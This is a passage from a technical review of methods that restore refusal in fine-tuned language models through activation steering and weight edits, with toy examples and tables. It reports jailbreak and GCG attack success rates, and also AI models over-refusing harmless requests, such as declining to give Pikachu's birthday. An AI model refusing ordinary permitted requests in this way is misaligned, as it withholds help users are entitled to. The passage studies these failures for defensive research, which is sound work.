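These sweeps don't separate the effect of K from the effect of the total push. At the same α, 96 heads receive four times as many pushes as 24 do. Results at K = 96 could therefore get worse for the same reason they do at high α, and a lower α might fix this. Testing a grid of K and α values would have shown whether it does.

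Zhu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the settings on HEx-PHI and AdvBench, the same benchmarks they used for their main results. This probably makes those results look slightly better than they would on new requests. The effect is likely small compared with a fall from 70% to 3.33%, but it could matter when comparing SafetyLock with a method that performs similarly.

Steering harder towards safety can raise measured harmfulness. On AdvBench, this may be partly because string matching counts broken text as a successful attack. String matching can also err in the other direction, by counting a model stuck repeating "I cannot" as refusing.

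String matching can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-4's harmfulness grades for HEx-PHI also rose. Siu and colleagues saw similar reversals in their weakly aligned models. At strengths of 2 and 3, one Gemma model answered more harmful requests than it did without steering. Strong steering may disrupt the model's recognition of harm, or move activations past the region that the later layers treat as refusal. Neither study establishes which happens.

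### Tuning on held-out prompts

An operator who has the original model and one fine-tuned version could tune the repair as follows:

1. Set aside three groups of prompts with no overlap, for computing vectors, for tuning and for a final test. Each should contain harmful and harmless requests, and the harmless ones should include ordinary tasks from the customer's field as well as questions that merely sound dangerous.
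2. Run both models on the tuning prompts without steering. The original model's refusal rates are the target.
3. Compute vectors in the original model and keep the best few layers, using a rule that values inducing refusal.
4. Try each layer in the fine-tuned model at several strengths, starting low. Classify every reply as a refusal, an answer or broken text, and read a sample by hand.
5. Discard settings that exceed fixed limits on over-refusal and broken text. From the rest, choose the one that leaves the fewest harmful requests answered, and prefer the weaker push if two are about equal.
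6. Run the final test once, with the chosen setting.

The table illustrates step 4 for one layer, using invented figures for 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Strength is in multiples of the raw difference in means. For the string-matching column, broken replies are assumed to contain no refusal phrase.

| Strength | Harmful: refused | Harmful: answered | Harmful: broken | ASR by string matching | Harmless: refused |
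|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 48% | 0% | 48% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| 2 | 90% | 3% | 7% | 10% | 24% |
| 3 | 71% | 2% | 27% | 29% | 46% |

Choosing by string matching alone would give a strength of 1.5, where the measured ASR is lowest. Above 1.5, this ASR rises even though the model answers fewer and fewer harmful requests. Limiting over-refusal to 5% and broken text to 1% gives a strength of 1.

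A small sample can't reliably show whether a model stays within a limit on refusing harmless prompts. At a refusal rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 harmless prompts and almost 4 points with 32, the number used in Arditi and colleagues' search. Thirty-two prompts may be enough to rank vectors by log-odds, but they are too few to check a 5% limit.

A sweep can also fail to find a good setting. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, steering raised Llama's refusal rate to 0.37 at best, compared with 0.92 in the clean model.

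### One strength for many fine-tuned versions

Zhu and colleagues argue that SafetyLock needs no recalibration for each fine-tuned model. They greatly reduced harm after three kinds of fine-tuning, which supports their claim for harmful requests. Over-refusal is the harder test, and Han and Takahashi found that it rose when they used α = 6 for eight different models.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* gives more direct evidence that the same vector can have a stronger effect in one model than in another. The refusal vector from the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B made the version trained on example answers refuse 85% of inputs, more than it did in the pre-trained model itself, but it worked less well in the official chat model. These versions differ more than most customers' models do, but it is plausible that the effect also varies between more similar models.

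The first toy example shows the problems a shared strength can cause. Suppose that harmless requests average 1.4 along the arrow and that a model refuses anything above 3.9. After fine-tuning, harmful requests average 3.4 in version A and 1.9 in version B. In both versions, individual requests vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

| Version and push | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
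|---|---|---|
| A, push of 1 | 69% | 7% |
| A, push of 2.2 | 96% | 38% |
| B, push of 1 | 16% | 7% |
| B, push of 2.2 | 58% | 38% |

A push of 1 helps A but leaves B answering most harmful requests. A push of 2.2 is too strong for A's harmless requests and still restores little more than half of B's refusals. No constant push would work well for B, because its activations for harmful and harmless requests are now too close together. Requests to the same model can also need pushes of different sizes, as *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) found when training models to refuse fewer harmless requests.

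A reasonable compromise is to keep the vector and layer fixed, start from a strength that worked on several fine-tuned versions, and adjust it for each new one. Testing six strengths on 400 prompts requires 2,400 replies per version, or 24 million for 10,000 versions, so even this takes far longer than SafetyLock's 0.01 seconds. The operator could first narrow the range of strengths with Arditi and colleagues' log-odds score, which needs only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. That score can't detect text that becomes incoherent later, so the final choice still requires full replies.

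## Steering every request or only harmful ones

Adding the same steering vector to every request's activations moves harmless requests as far towards refusal as harmful ones. Two methods make the steering depend on the request. Amplification strengthens the component an activation already has along the refusal direction, and gated steering adds the vector only when the request appears harmful. Both rely on information that fine-tuning may have damaged.

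### Three forms on the same two requests

Suppose again that an activation has two numbers. The first rises with harmfulness, the second is a refusal signal, and the model refuses when the second exceeds 2. Let v = (0, 1), a direction that changes only the refusal signal. In a fine-tuned model, a harmful request has the activation (3, 1.5) and a harmless one has (0.5, 0.4), so the model answers both.

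Constant addition, which SafetyLock uses, is

h' = h + α·v

With α = 1, the harmful request moves to (3, 2.5) and the harmless one to (0.5, 1.4). Amplification is

h' = h + λ(v·h)·v

With λ = 1, it doubles the second number, which gives (3, 3) and (0.5, 0.8). Gated addition is

h' = h + g·α·v

where g is 1 if the request looks harmful and 0 otherwise. The test for harm can use a different direction from v. If it checks whether the first number exceeds 1.5, then with α = 2 the harmful request moves to (3, 3.5) and the harmless one stays where it is.

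All three repairs work here because fine-tuning has only weakened the refusal signal. The table adds two harmful requests to more badly damaged models and shows the second number after steering. A number above 2 means the model refuses.

| Request | Activation | Constant, α = 1 | Constant, α = 2 | Amplified, λ = 1 | Gated, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refusal signal weakened | (3, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
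| Harmful, refusal signal mostly lost | (3, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Harmful, harm no longer represented | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless | (0.5, 0.4) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The constant push either misses the badly damaged cases or makes the model refuse everything.

Amplification fails once little of the refusal signal remains. In the second row, λ would have to exceed 3 for the model to refuse the harmful request, and above 4 the model would also refuse the harmless one. If fine-tuning has made v·h negative for a harmful request, amplification pushes the activation away from refusal. A direction that mixes harmfulness with refusal, such as the earlier (3, 4), leaves more signal to amplify.

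The gate still works when the model has lost its refusal signal, but it fails when the model no longer represents the harm. The gate's accuracy also limits how well the repair works, and raising α doesn't correct its mistakes. If the push is strong enough to make the model refuse every request that receives it, the model will refuse every harmless request that the gate mistakes for a harmful one, and it may still answer any harmful request that the gate misses.

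### Detecting harm in one model and borrowing refusal from another

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InferAligner*, proposed a gate for models that have learned a specialist field but not refusal. They reasoned that such a model may distinguish harmful requests without having learned how to respond to them. InferAligner therefore uses a vector from the specialist model only to detect harm, and a second vector from a safety-trained model to steer the activations.

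Both vectors are differences between mean activations at the last token of the prompt, scaled to length 1. Wang and colleagues computed them from 64 harmful instructions in AdvBench and 64 questions from TruthfulQA. The gate opens when the request's activation lies further along the specialist model's vector than the average for these 128 prompts. Because the two groups are the same size, this boundary is the midpoint between their means. When the gate opens, InferAligner adds the safety-trained model's vector at every token in a chosen set of layers.

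They tested it on Llama-2 7B models they had fine-tuned for finance, medicine and mathematics, using a steering vector from Llama-2-7b-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the replies. The jailbreak set combined ten jailbreak prompts with 50 harmful instructions.

| Specialist model | ASR, plain requests | ASR, jailbreaks | Accuracy in its field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 38.4% → 0.0% | 48.2% → 0.2% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
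| Medicine | 31.6% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 0.0% | 42.7% → 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 36.8% → 0.0% | 42.2% → 0.0% | 39.0% → 39.0% |

These results are excellent, but they do not show that InferAligner repairs fine-tuning damage. Wang and colleagues started from the pre-trained Llama-2, so the specialist models had no safety training to lose. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the chat model on the same data, but even without steering it answered at most 0.7% of plain harmful requests, which left almost no refusal to restore. The experiment shows that a refusal vector can work in a model that shares only pre-trained weights with the model it came from. This is arguably harder than transferring a vector from a model to its own fine-tuned version.

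The test was easier for the gate than real use would be. AdvBench consists mainly of commands and TruthfulQA of questions, so the gate may partly have learned to tell commands from questions. The harmful test requests also came from AdvBench. The unchanged accuracies suggest that the gate rarely opened on ordinary tasks, but those tasks were exam questions and financial headlines, which seldom sound dangerous. A medical model also receives questions about lethal doses, which are much more likely to open the gate by mistake.

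### Gates with a tuned threshold

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which uses two vectors taken from the model it steers. A condition vector c detects the kind of request, and a behaviour vector v causes refusal. To build c for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and took the main direction of variation between the two groups.

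The gate opens when the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto c exceeds a threshold. Written out, this similarity is

|c·h| / (|c| |h|)

The formula depends on the activation's direction but not its length. With c = (1, 0), the harmful request (3, 1.5) scores 0.89 and the harmless one (0.5, 0.4) scores 0.78, although the first coordinate is six times larger in the harmful request. Changing that coordinate's sign doesn't change the score, so (−3, 1.5) also scores 0.89. Lee and colleagues apply a squashing function to the projection first, but these properties largely remain. They search for the layer and threshold that best separate harmful from harmless requests, and for whether the gate should open above or below the threshold.

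*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, reports that CAST's official implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. The gate would therefore miss a reply that becomes harmful partway through.

The condition for steering can be a request's topic instead of its harmfulness. For example, Lee and colleagues describe a rule to refuse everything that is not about legal advice. Such a rule could suit a specialist model that has lost its representation of harm, because the rule needs only a representation of the topic. It would still let through harmful requests about the law.

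Lee and colleagues' models include public fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, but they did not compare these with an original model or take vectors from one. Chhabra and colleagues ran CAST on the five medical, legal and financial models they used to test their own repair. CAST raised the refusal rate on harmless Alpaca instructions by 56 to 66 percentage points, which is surprising because Lee and colleagues also use Alpaca for their harmless requests. The thresholds may have been badly set, or fine-tuning may have moved ordinary activations across the boundary, but the figures don't show which.

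Gates can also fail in models that have had no further fine-tuning. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested three gates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. CAST, with its threshold tuned at layer 13, classified many harmless mathematics problems as harmful. A second gate, which compares each request with typical harmful and harmless examples, missed many harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

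Their own gate separated the datasets better. It averages the cosine similarity between the request's activation and a refusal vector across all layers, and opens when the average is positive. They compute the refusal vector from harmful prompts only, as the mean activation for prompts the model refuses minus the mean for those it answers. The gate therefore measures how far the model already leans towards refusing, rather than whether the request is harmful.

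This could be a serious weakness in a fine-tuned model. If the refusal signal has disappeared, the gate will stay closed on the requests that need steering. In the table above, the gate would have to distinguish a harmful request with a refusal signal of 0.5 from a harmless one with 0.4. A gate based on harmfulness is better for a repair, as long as the fine-tuned model still represents harm.

### Learning a push that vanishes on harmless requests

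AlphaSteer, a method that Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaSteer*, has no threshold. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix Δ to get the push:

h' = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be almost zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. They obtain this in three steps:

1. Collect the last-token activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H. The condition for leaving these prompts alone is ΔH = 0.
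2. Find the directions in which these activations have no component, which form the null space of H. In practice, the activations have at least a small component in almost every direction, so the method treats the directions with the smallest components as if they were zero. Let P be the matrix that keeps only these directions. Any matrix of the form Δ = MP then gives almost no push on the harmless prompts.
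3. Choose M by least squares so that MPh is close to r for a set of harmful activations, with a penalty on large entries.

The target in step 3 is the same vector r for every harmful prompt, so the solution simplifies. Every column of Δ is a multiple of r, and the update becomes

h' = h + λ(w·h)·r

for some fixed vector w. Ordinary amplification uses one direction both to measure the request and to push it. AlphaSteer pushes along r but measures along w, which it chooses so that w·h is near 0 for harmless activations and near 1 for harmful ones.

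For the two requests in the first example, r = (0, 2) and w = (0.89, −1.11) do this. The harmful request (3, 1.5) gives w·h = 1.0 and receives the full push of 2. The harmless request (0.5, 0.4) gives 0, so its activation doesn't change. But a harmless request that sounds more dangerous, with activation (1.5, 0.4), gives 0.89. Its second number rises to 2.2, so the model refuses it. The constraint protects only activations that resemble those in H, so an operator should include alarming but harmless questions from the customer's field in that sample.

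Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on the standard chat versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B, using seven jailbreak attacks. These models resisted between a fifth and a half of the attacks without steering and more than 90% with AlphaSteer. Adding r on every request raised this to 99% or more, so any advantage of AlphaSteer must come from how it handles harmless requests. Sheng and colleagues report that it largely preserved the models' general ability.

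They did not test it on fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning moves harmless activations too, and any movement along w produces an unwanted push. If the harmless request in the example drifted from (0.5, 0.4) to (1, 0.4), it would receive 45% of the full push. It would therefore make sense to take r from the original model and recompute w in each fine-tuned one. Recomputing w requires running prompts through the model but no gradient descent.

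### Moving only the tokens below a boundary

The gates above mostly make one decision per request. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, make one per token. They train a linear classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers, or compassionate from dismissive ones, and use its weights as the steering direction v, scaled to length 1. Let ρ = v·h be a token's position along this direction and m the classifier's boundary. Tokens above m stay as they are. For those below it, Herbster and colleagues propose two rules:

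- **Steer to target.** h' = h + (s − ρ)·v, which moves the token to a fixed position s among the good examples.
- **Steer to mirror.** h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)·v, which with α = 1 reflects the token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

They tested these rules on honesty and compassion, and left refusal to future work. One of their honesty tests used Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial data, which had lowered its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding the honesty vector from the original model raised this to 79.4% with the target rule and 74.6% with the mirror rule. The same vector gave 81.2% and 75.5% in the original model, so it worked almost as well after fine-tuning. Both steered models scored well above the unsteered original, so steering changed the behaviour rather than restoring it.

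The rules would need changing to work for refusal, because a harmless request normally lies on the non-refusing side of the boundary and should stay there. With v = (0, 1), a boundary of 2 and a target of 3, the target rule moves the harmful request's refusal signal from 1.5 to 3 and the harmless one's from 0.4 to 3. The mirror rule is worse because it moves them to 2.5 and 3.6, putting the harmless request further into refusal than the harmful one.

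Herbster and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem when steering for honesty. On Llama, the activations for ordinary prompts lay near or below the boundary, and the target rule reduced the model's general ability. A direction computed from safe and unsafe answers might avoid the problem if ordinary answers fall on the safe side. Otherwise, these rules need a separate test for harm.

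### Rank-One Safety Injection

An operator can write an input-dependent push into the weights as well. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call their version Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI). They present it as amplifying the model's safety direction s, which they compute as a difference in means and scale to length 1. For each matrix W that writes into the residual stream, the edit is

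W' = W + α s w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W. If x is the input to this matrix and h = Wx the output, then

h' = h + α(w̄·x)·s

Each row of W produces one number of h, so w̄·x is the average of the numbers in h. The strength of the push therefore depends on this average and not, as in amplification, on the component of h along s. An output of (3, 1.5) has an average of 2.25 and is pushed towards refusal, while (3, −3) has an average of 0 and isn't pushed at all. If the average is about the same for most text, ROSI is close to constant addition, which would fit Abu Shairah and colleagues' description of "a small, consistent push".

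Abu Shairah and colleagues tested it on nine ordinary chat models and on four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. Dolphin models refuse so rarely that their difference in means contains hardly any refusal. During extraction, they therefore gave these models a system prompt telling them to reject harmful requests, then removed it for the tests. The table shows the share of 550 harmful requests that each model refused, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

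| Dolphin model based on | No edit | ROSI, prompt used in extraction | ROSI, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

The last column supports the earlier argument against taking the vector from a model that no longer refuses, because doing so made three of the four models worse. The prompt can avoid this problem when the original model is unavailable. A direction from an official chat model might also have worked, but Abu Shairah and colleagues did not try one.

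The edited models still complied with at least 99.4% of 512 Alpaca instructions, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. But the reported refusal rates are probably too high. A rate of about 65% is implausible for a model trained to comply, and Llama Guard may have counted harmless replies as refusals. The edited Llama 3.1 model had a perfect score but still answered 47.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, another benchmark, down from 54.7% before the edit.

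Among the ordinary chat models, ROSI increased refusal most in those that had refused least. It raised Yi 6B's refusal rate from 81.3% to 99.5%, while compliance with Alpaca instructions fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. Compliance fell further in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%.

### SPECTRA and its claim about harmless requests

SPECTRA, the full repair method of Chhabra and colleagues, is a true amplification. It adds a restriction to the weight edit described earlier, W' = W + α r rᵀ W, with the refusal direction r from the original model:

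W' = W + α r rᵀ Π W

To build Π, Chhabra and colleagues run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model, collect the outputs of W, and find the directions in which these outputs are largest. Π keeps the part of an output that lies in these directions and discards the rest.

Their theorem states that this edit is equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the input. The proof takes one line. With h = Wx,

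h' = W'x = Wx + α r rᵀ Π W x = h + βr, where β = α r·(Πh)

Chhabra and colleagues then argue that β is large for harmful requests and close to zero for harmless ones, because Π comes from harmful prompts, but the theorem doesn't imply this. β is zero only if Πh has no component along r, and the construction of Π doesn't remove the directions that harmful and harmless text share. AlphaSteer uses harmless activations to exclude those directions explicitly.

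Π also discards less than the term "low-rank" suggests. In the Llama-2 models, it keeps 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions for medicine and finance, and 3,096 for law, so even a random output would keep about half of its squared length in the first two domains and three quarters in law. In Chhabra and colleagues' measurements, the strength distinguishes harmful from harmless requests only in some cases. In the medical Llama-2, the strong contrast between them at the last token almost disappeared at the fifth-to-last.

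The results for the repaired models are still good. The table shows each model's attack success rate on harmful requests from its own field and under GCG, and the change in its refusal rate on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions.

| Fine-tuned model | ASR, requests in its field | ASR, GCG | Change in harmless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 28.78% → 11.56% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 points |
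| Llama-2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-2, finance | 8.45% → 7.05% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.44% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma-2, finance | 71.83% → 7.04% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 points |

SPECTRA made four of the five models clearly better at refusing harmful requests in their own field, but the financial Llama-2 refused only about two more of the 142 test requests. In the financial Gemma-2, the method reversed a large loss of refusal and caused little over-refusal, at least on Alpaca.

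The last column is consistent with a strength near zero on harmless requests, but also with a larger strength that is still too small to cause refusals. In the first example, amplification doubled the harmless request's refusal signal from 0.4 to 0.8, but the model still answered. Alpaca is also an easy test because Chhabra and colleagues used other Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples when they computed r.

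Results on other harmless inputs suggest that the strength isn't always negligible. After the edit, the financial Gemma-2's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 91.0% to 86.0%. The medical Llama-2's scores on two medical tests didn't change, so the claim may hold better for some models and inputs than for others.

On the same five models and Alpaca test, ROSI increased refusals of harmless requests by 5.7 to 9.5 points, while constant addition increased them by 88.9 to 98.5. Chhabra and colleagues do not report how many harmful requests the models refused at those settings, and constant addition that makes a model refuse nearly everything is far too strong for a repair. A fairer comparison would adjust each method until the models refused the same share of harmful requests. It would also measure β on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest.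 These are likely to have a larger component along r than a typical Alpaca instruction.

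## Over-refusal, fluency and lost ability

A repair that makes a fine-tuned model refuse harmful requests again may also make it refuse harmless ones, produce broken or repetitive text, or do worse at tasks it could do before.

Each side effect of steering needs its own test. Benchmarks such as XSTest measure over-refusal, and benchmarks such as MMLU measure ability. To detect broken text, researchers read replies, run programs that flag oddities such as long strings without spaces, or measure perplexity.

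One cost can also distort the measurement of another. If a steered model refuses an exam question, its accuracy falls even though it may know the answer. Broken text can cause worse errors. In Han and Takahashi's study, one fine-tuned Qwen model answered a harmful request with a run of exclamation marks and symbols. The judges recorded a successful attack because their instructions for that benchmark counted any reply that didn't clearly refuse as a success.

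### SafetyLock's own figures

Zhu and colleagues report that SafetyLock has small side effects. On 500 prompts from Alpaca, the model gave a normal response to 98.1% with SafetyLock and 99.4% without it. With a weight-editing method that they tested for comparison, the rate was 26.8%, so the test can at least detect severe damage. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction word problems, accuracy was 85.57% with SafetyLock and 86.33% for the original model.

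These differences are tiny, so SafetyLock evidently doesn't badly harm the model's performance on ordinary tasks. The AddSub figures fit 338 and 341 correct answers, assuming the test had its usual 395 problems, and a gap of three could easily be chance. On the 500 Alpaca prompts, the number without a normal response rose from three to nine or ten (98.1% of 500 is 490.5).

Ordinary prompts are a weak test of over-refusal, though, because they lie far from the point at which a model refuses. In the first toy example, harmless requests averaged 1.4 along the refusal direction and the model refused anything above 3.9. Suppose that harmless requests with alarming words average 2.6, and that both groups vary with a standard deviation of 1. A push of 1 then has these effects:

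| Harmless requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6% | 7% |
| Alarming words | 10% | 38% |

The same amount of steering lowers the score by 6 points on one set and 28 on the other. The second set includes questions such as how to kill a computer process, which are rare in Alpaca.

The Alpaca test was probably easier than that. Zhu and colleagues' safety scores for the model in this comparison match those of the Llama-3 8B model they had fine-tuned on Alpaca. If it was the same model, it had just been trained, over five passes, to answer prompts of this kind.

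### Public fine-tuned models

Han and Takahashi ran a harder test on the eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B that they also used to retest SafetyLock. They scored each model on 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total, grouped into safety, cyber-misuse, over-refusal and general ability. Higher scores are better in all four groups. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model accepts, so a score of 30 means it refuses 70% of them.

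SafetyLock has been compared with two methods that edit a model's weights. One of them, RESTA, trains a copy of the official chat model to be unsafe, subtracts the copy's weights from the official model's, and adds half the difference to the fine-tuned model's weights.

The other edit is their own Safety Direction Adapter. It has the same form as the simple amplifying edit described earlier, but gives each layer its own difference in means v from the official model, scaled to length 1. It adds

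λ v (vᵀW)

to each matrix W that writes into the residual stream, with λ = 0.2 for the small models. They compute this update once from the official model and store it, so the W inside it is evidently the official model's matrix. The edit therefore adds a fifth of what the official matrix would have written along v for the same input. If fine-tuning has made a layer write less along v, the stored update still carries part of the original contribution. An operator can load or remove it like any other small add-on to a model.

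The table gives average scores for the eight models, with the official chat model for comparison.

| Condition | Safety | Cyber-misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
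| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

SafetyLock raised safety by 5.8 points, about as much as RESTA did, but it also increased refusals of harmless prompts by 13.8 points, from 70% to about 84%, and lowered general ability by 6.2 points. RESTA slightly reduced over-refusal. The adapter raised safety the most, by 8.5 points, and increased over-refusal by 2.1 points.

This result counts against SafetyLock as Han and Takahashi ran it, but there are reasons not to generalise from it. They tried SafetyLock at only one strength, α = 6, which may have been too high for such small models. They also fixed RESTA's strength, but were prepared to lower the adapter's λ if a small set of trial prompts produced broken text.

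The adapter also had an advantage in the data it used. Its directions came from about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark (apart from one mixed cyber-misuse set), and the scores come from the remaining 40%. SafetyLock and RESTA used datasets released by their own developers. This difference could partly explain the adapter's lead of under three points on safety.

The fall in general ability is hard to interpret because the unrepaired models already scored only 7.3. The score averages MMLU and a set of reasoning problems, so these models got at most 14.6% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. They must often have failed to give an answer that the judges could accept. SafetyLock's 1.1 therefore can't measure lost knowledge. More refusals or broken text would explain it better, but Han and Takahashi report their scan for broken text only for the adapter. The scan flagged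 1.70% of replies with the adapter and 1.60% without it. It checked mainly for missing spaces and huge unbroken strings, so it would not catch a model that repeats a well-formed sentence.

### Judges who disagree

The three judge models decided each score by majority vote. All three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 replies from models with the adapter. Each judgement had two possible answers, such as "refusal" or "accept", so three judges answering by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time.

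The judges were probably not choosing at random. If one labels most replies as refusals and another labels very few that way, they will usually disagree, and the third will decide most cases. Two of the judges agreed on only 36.2% of replies, which is consistent with this explanation. Han and Takahashi also had a separate AI judge check samples of 240 replies. It agreed with the majority on 95.4% of the MMLU replies but only 67.5% of the replies to harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

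So the absolute over-refusal scores are not very reliable. Differences between two versions of the same model are more reliable, because a judge's constant bias affects both versions equally. For the adapter on the Llama group, the over-refusal score fell under each judge alone, by 0.7, 1.4 and 2.5 points, whereas the large safety gain disappeared under two of the three. Nobody has published the same breakdown for SafetyLock, but its score fell by 13.8 points, far more than the judges disagreed about the adapter. Over-refusal therefore probably did rise, though by an uncertain amount.

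A separate problem is that the four-way average can favor over-refusal. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every prompt would score 100 on safety, 100 on cyber-misuse and 0 on the other two, for an average of 50. That is higher than the average for the official chat model and every repaired model in the table above, so the four scores have to be read separately.

### When refusal isn't what the model lost

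Before repairing any models, Han and Takahashi measured how fine-tuning had changed them. Besides the small Llama models, they audited four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B, four from Llama-3.1-8B and four from Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows the average change in each score from fine-tuning, then from adding the adapter.

| Models and step | Safety | Cyber-misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
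| Llama 1B, fine-tuning | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Llama 1B, adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 1.7B, fine-tuning | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Qwen 1.7B, adapter | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuning | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Llama 8B, adapter | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 27B, fine-tuning | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |
| Qwen 27B, adapter | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

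Fine-tuning damaged general ability more than safety in every group of models and in 15 of the 20 individual models. A Llama 1B model trained to write code lost 12.4 points of general ability and 3.1 of safety, and it refused fewer harmless prompts than the official model did. Han and Takahashi picked the models for variety from those with informative documentation, so the proportions may not hold for public models in general. Their sample also includes some models whose developers removed refusal on purpose. Still, operators will often be wrong if they assume that a fine-tuned model has mainly lost refusal.

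The small Qwen models had the opposite fault. All four refused more harmless prompts than the official model, and the average refusal rate rose from about 54% to 74%. In the most extreme case, a model trained to call software tools gained 18.5 points on its safety score but lost 29.7 points on its over-refusal score. When asked for the birthday of Pikachu, a cartoon character, it replied that it couldn't provide that information.

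Adding refusal is the wrong repair for a model that already refuses too many harmless prompts. The adapter made the Qwen group's over-refusal slightly worse, and a stronger version, which applied one direction from a middle layer at every layer with λ = 1, did much more harm. The safety score rose by 12.2 points and the cyber-misuse score by 26.8, but the models refused about 95% of the harmless prompts and general ability fell by 12.8 points. The four-way average still rose by 1.1 points.

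If the fine-tuned model already refuses more harmless prompts than the original, a constant push towards refusal can only make over-refusal worse. Comparing the two models without steering, recommended earlier as a step in tuning, will show whether this is the case.

### Larger models

The 8B and 27B models are a better test of general ability because they scored 23.1 and 43.0 on it before repair. At 8B, the adapter improved safety by 1.3 points and the cyber-misuse score by 3.9, but worsened over-refusal by 4.4. The fine-tuned 8B models were already slightly safer than the official one before repair. At 27B, safety rose by 5.6 points, over-refusal worsened by 7.6, and general ability fell by 2.5.

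Han and Takahashi conclude that scale amplifies the trade-off. However, they also doubled λ to 0.4 for the larger models, and a stronger edit would probably do more damage at any model size. Running λ = 0.2 and 0.4 on both the small and the large models would separate the effect of model size from the effect of λ. They did not run SafetyLock or RESTA on the larger models, so the 1B comparison remains the only independent test of SafetyLock against other repairs on public models.

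### Harmless by comparison with what?

A difference in means depends on the harmless prompts as much as on the harmful ones. For the adapter, Han and Takahashi first took the harmless prompts from their over-refusal and general-ability benchmarks. They suspected that subtracting the average of these prompts made the models behave worse on them, so they replaced them with 2,427 Alpaca instructions and changed nothing else.

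They tried this on Vikhr, a Llama 1B model, and on a Qwen 1.7B model that its developer had fine-tuned on harmful data. The adapter had worked poorly on both. The table shows the change from the unrepaired model with each comparison set.

| Model | Harmless set | Safety | Cyber-misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr | Benchmark prompts | +0.5 | −2.4 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
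| Vikhr | Alpaca | +1.1 | −0.3 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, harmful data | Benchmark prompts | +4.6 | +1.4 | −4.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen, harmful data | Alpaca | +1.6 | +3.2 | +4.5 | +1.8 |

With Alpaca, the adapter no longer made over-refusal worse in either model, but safety fell by three points in the Qwen model.

The result is useful but a little puzzling, because there is a good argument for expecting the reverse. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first rising with alarming wording and the second with real harm. Ordinary requests are at (0, 0), alarming but harmless ones at (3, 0), and harmful ones at (3, 3). Subtracting ordinary requests from harmful ones gives the direction (3, 3), which includes alarming wording. Subtracting alarming but harmless requests instead gives (0, 3), which contains only harm. Amplifying this second direction would not move the alarming but harmless requests,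 so it should cause less over-refusal.

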